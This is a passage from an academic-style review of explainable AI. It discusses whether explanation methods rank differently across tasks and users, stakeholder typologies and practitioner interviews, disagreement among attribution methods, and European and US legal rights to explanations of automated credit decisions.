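A single score would also have to work for different kinds of users. The experiments above don't show whether one could, because the professionals and the laypeople did different tasks. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes a more direct comparison by Han and others from 2023. Laypeople based their trust on how faithful an explanation was to the model, while experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already knew. This fits Haufe and colleagues' warning that experts may reject correct explanations. Experts could therefore trust the most faithful explanation least, even though laypeople trust it most.

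In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose participants differed in knowledge and experience. Some of these papers reported that experience affected confidence, trust or how useful people found an explanation, which are mostly participants' opinions. To learn whether the best explanation for a decision depends on expertise, researchers would have to give experts and laypeople the same explanations on the same task and measure what they decide.

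### What a reversal would show

If one explanation method really is better than another for approving loans but worse for detecting fraud, no single score for each method can rank them correctly on both tasks. Different measures of success can cause the same problem on a single task. The two-feature formula is the most convincing case, because it was better for predicting the model but worse for catching its mistakes, and the harm appeared in three out of four experiments. The reversals between tasks are less certain, because inconsistent results can also come from differences in how the studies were run. A 2024 survey by Rong and others gave this as the main explanation, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

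Some rankings are the same across tasks. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports an experiment by Chen and others (not the team that compared Shapley values on loan data) in which non-experts classified both tabular records and texts. They made the most accurate decisions on both tasks when shown similar examples. Highlighting important features ranked last on the tabular records, below no help, and second on the texts. A single score could therefore describe examples, at least on these two tasks, but not highlighting.

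A reversal in the ranking of methods between tasks, even if it were certain, would not count against a theory that takes the task and the user as inputs. But it would not support a theory that only allows for reversals, because such a theory also allows for a constant ranking. It would support a theory that predicted in advance which methods would change places, and on which tasks.

None of these experiments tested a prediction of that kind from a general theory. Han and colleagues' account of attribution methods as local approximations explains why rankings change when a test alters features differently, but those tests involved no people. *The Standard Interpretable Model* would lead us to expect that people can predict the output of a simple formula in familiar terms, as they could with apartment prices, but it has no premise about what people fail to notice while reading the formula.

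Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer with their idea that too much information hides unusual cases. They designed their fourth experiment to test it, and the harm disappeared when they added the warning. However, their preregistered hypotheses stated only that the groups would differ. This included the groups who saw the warning, and those groups did not differ significantly.

The most general candidate is the decision theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025). It measures the value of an explanation by how much the explanation could improve the decision a person would make without it. Suppose loan officers judge 80 applicants in 100 correctly without explanations, and the best possible way of combining their judgements with the explanations gets 81 right. The explanations then contain almost nothing about repayment that the officers' judgements don't already reflect.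 The paper applied this reasoning to two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people detect deceptive texts in the first, but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative in the second. The paper found that the explanations in the second experiment added little to what people could already tell.

This uses one principle to explain a difference between tasks, but only after the results were known. The principle's ceiling of 81 also leaves out the possibility that an explanation can prompt an officer to look again at the application and notice something he had missed. The paper finds that most of the potential benefit comes from bringing out such information. Whether he will notice it depends on his attention and expertise, which are hard to calculate beforehand.

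Researchers could still run a proper test by collecting officers' unaided decisions on two kinds of loan, calculating which explanations should help with each, and publishing the two rankings before showing anyone an explanation. Colin and colleagues' idea would be even easier to test, because researchers can measure how similar the highlighted regions are before any participant sees a map. If the idea is right, maps should help with a new pair of animals that differ in their surroundings, but not with a pair that differ only in the shape of their ears.

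## What stakeholders and laws ask for

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which explanations participants received. Typologies, interviews and laws provide evidence of what people want to know about a model and what they have a right to know. A theory that takes the asker as an input needs this evidence to describe the asker correctly.

### Roles, knowledge and aims

One way to describe people is by their role. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles and applies them to a loan application.

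| Role | In a loan application | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's developers, or an outside company | To improve the system |
| Operator | Staff who deal with customers | To give the system the right data and pass on its results |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide how to act on the results | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | To know the reason for the decision, and perhaps challenge or change it |
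| Data-subject | Past applicants whose records trained the model | To know how the system uses their data |
| Examiner | A financial regulator or ombudsman | To check that the system complies with the rules |

A data-subject, such as a past applicant who asks the bank to delete his record, may also want to know whether the deletion will change anything. Deleting the record has no effect on a neural network until someone retrains it, but it immediately affects a model that compares each new applicant with similar past ones.

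Examiners have the most demanding needs. An examiner who investigates a past refusal needs the explanation the bank would have given at the time, and may want to try new inputs on the system as it was then. Meeting these needs takes a lot of work if the model keeps changing. Outside evaluators of large language models face the same difficulty, because they can't recheck a finding once the company has replaced the model.

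*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that a role mixes up what a person knows with what she is trying to do, so it describes the two separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory learned through study), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject area of the data, or the wider social setting.

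Among stakeholders' needs, the paper lists two long-term goals, understanding and trust, and seven objectives: improving the model, checking compliance with rules, acting on an output, justifying an action, finding out how one's data are used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. People pursue these objectives through smaller tasks. For example, detecting discrimination can help someone contest a decision or decide how much to rely on the model.

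The loan example shows why the separation matters. Three refused applicants may have the same role but need different things:

| What the applicant thinks | What she needs |
|---|---|
| The bank has the wrong figure for her income. | The figures that the bank used |
| The refusal is fair, but she wants a loan next year. | A change that would be enough |
| The bank's rule is unfair to people from her neighbourhood. | Refusal rates by neighbourhood, and how they come about |

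All three applicants are decision-subjects. If a bank designed one explanation for that role, such as the smallest rise in income that would lead to approval, it would help the second applicant but not the third. The third needs what the regulator needs, even though the regulator has a different role, that of examiner.

Grouping people by role can also hide useful knowledge. Suppose a loan officer with no training in machine learning knows that local fishing crews earn most of their money in summer. He can see that a figure based on their March pay understates their income. The role-based scheme makes the system's creators responsible for improving it, so a bank that followed the scheme might give him no way to report the mistake.

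People also differ in how much of the mechanism they need to understand. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) illustrates this with a light switch. Someone with a functional understanding knows that flipping the switch turns on the light, while someone with a structural understanding knows that it closes a circuit and lets current heat the filament. The applicant who wants a loan next year needs only a functional understanding of the bank's model, but a developer who has to repair it needs a structural one.

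Suresh and colleagues also use a loan system as an example. They consider an explanation incomplete if it leaves out the social background, such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain districts. For our bank, this would mean explaining why people in some neighbourhoods have lower incomes. The bank can't learn that by examining its software, though it may be what the regulator cares about most.

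Suresh and colleagues tested their framework on 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the stakeholders in them. This shows that the framework's vocabulary is broad, but not that it can predict which explanation will help someone. The framework combines nine pairings of knowledge and context with seven objectives, which makes 63 cases, and it doesn't assign an explanation to any of them. Its main value for a unified theory is in showing that the theory needs at least two inputs about the user, what they can understand and what they want to achieve. Theories that take the user as a parameter have so far concentrated on the first.

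### Who received explanations in practice

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the typical organisation.

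The engineers who had built the models received most of the explanations and used them to find faults. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most common readers, and the people affected by decisions rarely saw any. The most common method was feature attribution, usually in the form of Shapley values.

One organisation helped lenders explain their credit-risk models. Before a model launched, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values to check that it relied on the features a person would use. The organisation preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations often went against human intuition. This is a doubtful reason, since a correct explanation can surprise an expert, as in the example of the eighty-year-old patient. The organisation did not yet show applicants the attributions as reasons for the model's output, but hoped to do so eventually.

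One organisation used a model to predict loan repayment and judged the explanations given to its loan officers by completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the right total. The two conflicting Shapley attributions for the loan model both pass this check, so passing it doesn't show that an explanation answers the officers' question.

An insurer wanted to show drivers how it had priced people like them, so it used a method that finds the training records with the most influence on a prediction. These records belonged to very unusual drivers, who influenced the predictions for everybody. The method had correctly found the most influential records, but the insurer had wanted records of similar drivers.

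The organisations gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Experts had to check the explanations first, some took too long to compute, and some suggested changes that nobody could make. Three organisations worried about privacy, because explanations can reveal information about the model or its training data. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations lacked a way to decide why they wanted an explanation, and recommend asking each group of stakeholders what they need to know and what they will do with the answer.

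Hong, Hullman and Bertini's industry study, *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), found that the people who build, test and use a model negotiate what interpretability means as the project goes on. A refused applicant usually has no part in this.

### When explanation methods disagree

Even engineers, who receive most of the explanations, often get conflicting ones. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who all used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. All but one thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs.

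Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose one method's top three features for a refused applicant are income (−), debt (−) and age (+), and another's are income (+), debt (−) and savings (−).

| Measure | What has to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | It is also in the same place | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | It is in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
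| Signed rank agreement | Place and sign both match | 1/3 |

Two more measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user has chosen.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets covering criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed, and they generally disagreed more about the loan applicants, who were described by twenty features, than about the defendants, who were described by seven. For the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

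Some of the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. For the data on defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two random lists of five would share 71 per cent of their features on average, and always at least 60 per cent, so fairly high feature agreement there means little.

The disagreements on the tabular data also followed a pattern. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree. This is what we should expect if the pairs measure different things. For our refused applicant, plain gradients give income +1 and methods like Integrated Gradients give it −0.5. Sign agreement is zero, but both explanations are right. At least some of the disagreement in the study is probably like this, and there the engineer has to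 decide what she wants to know rather than which method to trust.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations for a model that predicts criminal risk. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which they would rely on, but they were not asked what they would use it for. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of cases and gradient × input in 7 per cent. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33 per cent), that its explanation fitted their intuition (32 per cent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

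Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86 per cent without a principled method therefore refers to 12 people. It is reasonable evidence that good practice was not well established in 2022, but a poor estimate of how many practitioners lacked it.

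*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer choose how much. This could reduce confusion among engineers, but agreement doesn't make an explanation correct, and methods that measure different things should give different results. For example, if a linear model uses income, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients give income opposite signs for everyone who earns less than the reference income.

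### What European courts require for a refused customer

Laws are also evidence of what people demand from explanations, and they usually specify who should receive them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

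A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment had gone against her. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

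That court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least the customer's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list other scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check this information.

The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation therefore had to be both faithful and intelligible. The Court also said that it must enable her to give her view of the decision and contest it. Explanations can be compared by that standard, and even an accurate one fails if it leaves her unable to contest the decision.

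According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Our bank could tell an applicant that it refused her because her income is half a standard deviation below average, that it would have accepted her with an average income, and that her neighbourhood made no difference. She could then check whether the bank had her income right. She would still have no evidence that the rule disadvantages people from her neighbourhood, because that evidence concerns other applicants.

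The agency had argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. National law may not deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

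### Different duties to different recipients

The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions for deployers (the organisations that use a system) and the people the system affects. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly harms their interests. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The systems covered by Article 86 generally include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

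A bank that buys its model therefore has to give a different kind of information from the kind it receives. Accuracy figures would help it decide how far to rely on the model's scores, but wouldn't tell it why a particular applicant got a low one. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 can also apply when an officer makes the final decision using the system's output.

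The Act's requirements for high-risk systems have been delayed. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that they now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear whether the delay affects it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Because Congress put the duty in the Act itself, regulators can't remove it by changing their guidance on algorithms.

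The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These can give different answers. Suppose a lender awards points for income and for employment history:

| | Income | Employment history |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 10 | 10 |
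| Average for people who only just passed | 14 | 18 |
| Average for all applicants | 20 | 15 |

Her main weakness is her employment history if she is compared with people who only just passed, where she is 8 points short, but it is her income if she is compared with all applicants, where she is 10 points short. Choosing between these comparison groups is the same as choosing a reference input in feature attribution, and the law permits both groups. The first comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to pass next time, but the commentary doesn't require the lender to say how a factor counted against her or how much it would have to change.

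These laws show that legislators and judges distinguish explanations by recipient and purpose, much as the typologies do. They are weaker evidence about which explanations enable people to contest a decision successfully, since they only establish a right to an intelligible one.

### Needs that differ and needs that conflict

Stakeholders' needs differ without conflicting if each person would be satisfied with her own explanation, whatever the others received. The developer wants to know which inputs the function uses, and the regulator wants average scores by neighbourhood. The bank can give them separate explanations of the same model, or follow the proposal for "hospitable" records and put both answers in one document that shows where the answers differ.

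Needs conflict when one person makes demands about what another person learns. Dun & Bradstreet wanted to keep its formula from the customer, so giving the company a separate explanation would not have resolved the conflict. Our loan officer wants to see the outcomes of similar applicants, but those applicants may not want him to see their records. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owner could withhold such examples from people in some roles to protect personal data. The theorem on recourse shows that an applicant's demand for advice that works can also conflict with a regulator's demand that similar people get similar advice.

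Tomsett and colleagues also point out that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the system will game it. How serious this is depends on what information the model uses. Suppose half of all applicants apply during the day and half at night, and 5 per cent of the daytime applicants default, compared with 10 per cent of the night-time ones. A model could use the time of application to predict default. If the lender disclosed this, everyone might apply during the day, and 7.5 per cent of them would default. The time of application would no longer predict default, and nobody would have become more likely to repay. If the lender disclosed instead that it refuses people with large debts, some applicants would pay off their debts, which might make them more likely to repay the new loan. So the causal model of the world can help show whether disclosure and accuracy conflict.

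Secrecy is also a matter of degree. If a bank scores applicants with a linear formula of twenty features, giving a single applicant the gradient of their score reveals all twenty weights. Telling them that an extra £3,000 of income would have been enough reveals only one point at which the decision changes. An applicant who wants a loan next year may need nothing more. Someone who doubts the bank's statement needs a way to check it, but a court or an outside evaluator could do that without publishing the formula. Several apparent conflicts may shrink once we know what each person needs the explanation for.

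### Who settles the conflicts that remain

Tomsett and colleagues expected the system's owner to decide how much to explain to each role, and thought their typology would help owners plan for conflicting goals. This described most organisations in 2018 realistically, but the owner is often a party to the conflict. Under the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company can claim that information is secret, but an authority or court decides whether the claim outweighs the customer's right.

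A theory of interpretability could help that authority determine whether the two demands are really incompatible, find the least revealing explanation that still lets the customer contest the decision, and calculate how much of the formula each option would expose. These questions concern the model, the explanation and the user, so a general theory should be able to answer them.

Suppose, however, that the only explanation good enough to contest the decision would also let a competitor copy the formula. The authority then has to weigh the customer's right against the company's secret. Given the authority's weights, a theory could determine which disclosure is best, but two authorities with different weights would get different answers. Choosing between those answers would require premises about rights and fairness that don't follow from any account of what makes a model understandable.
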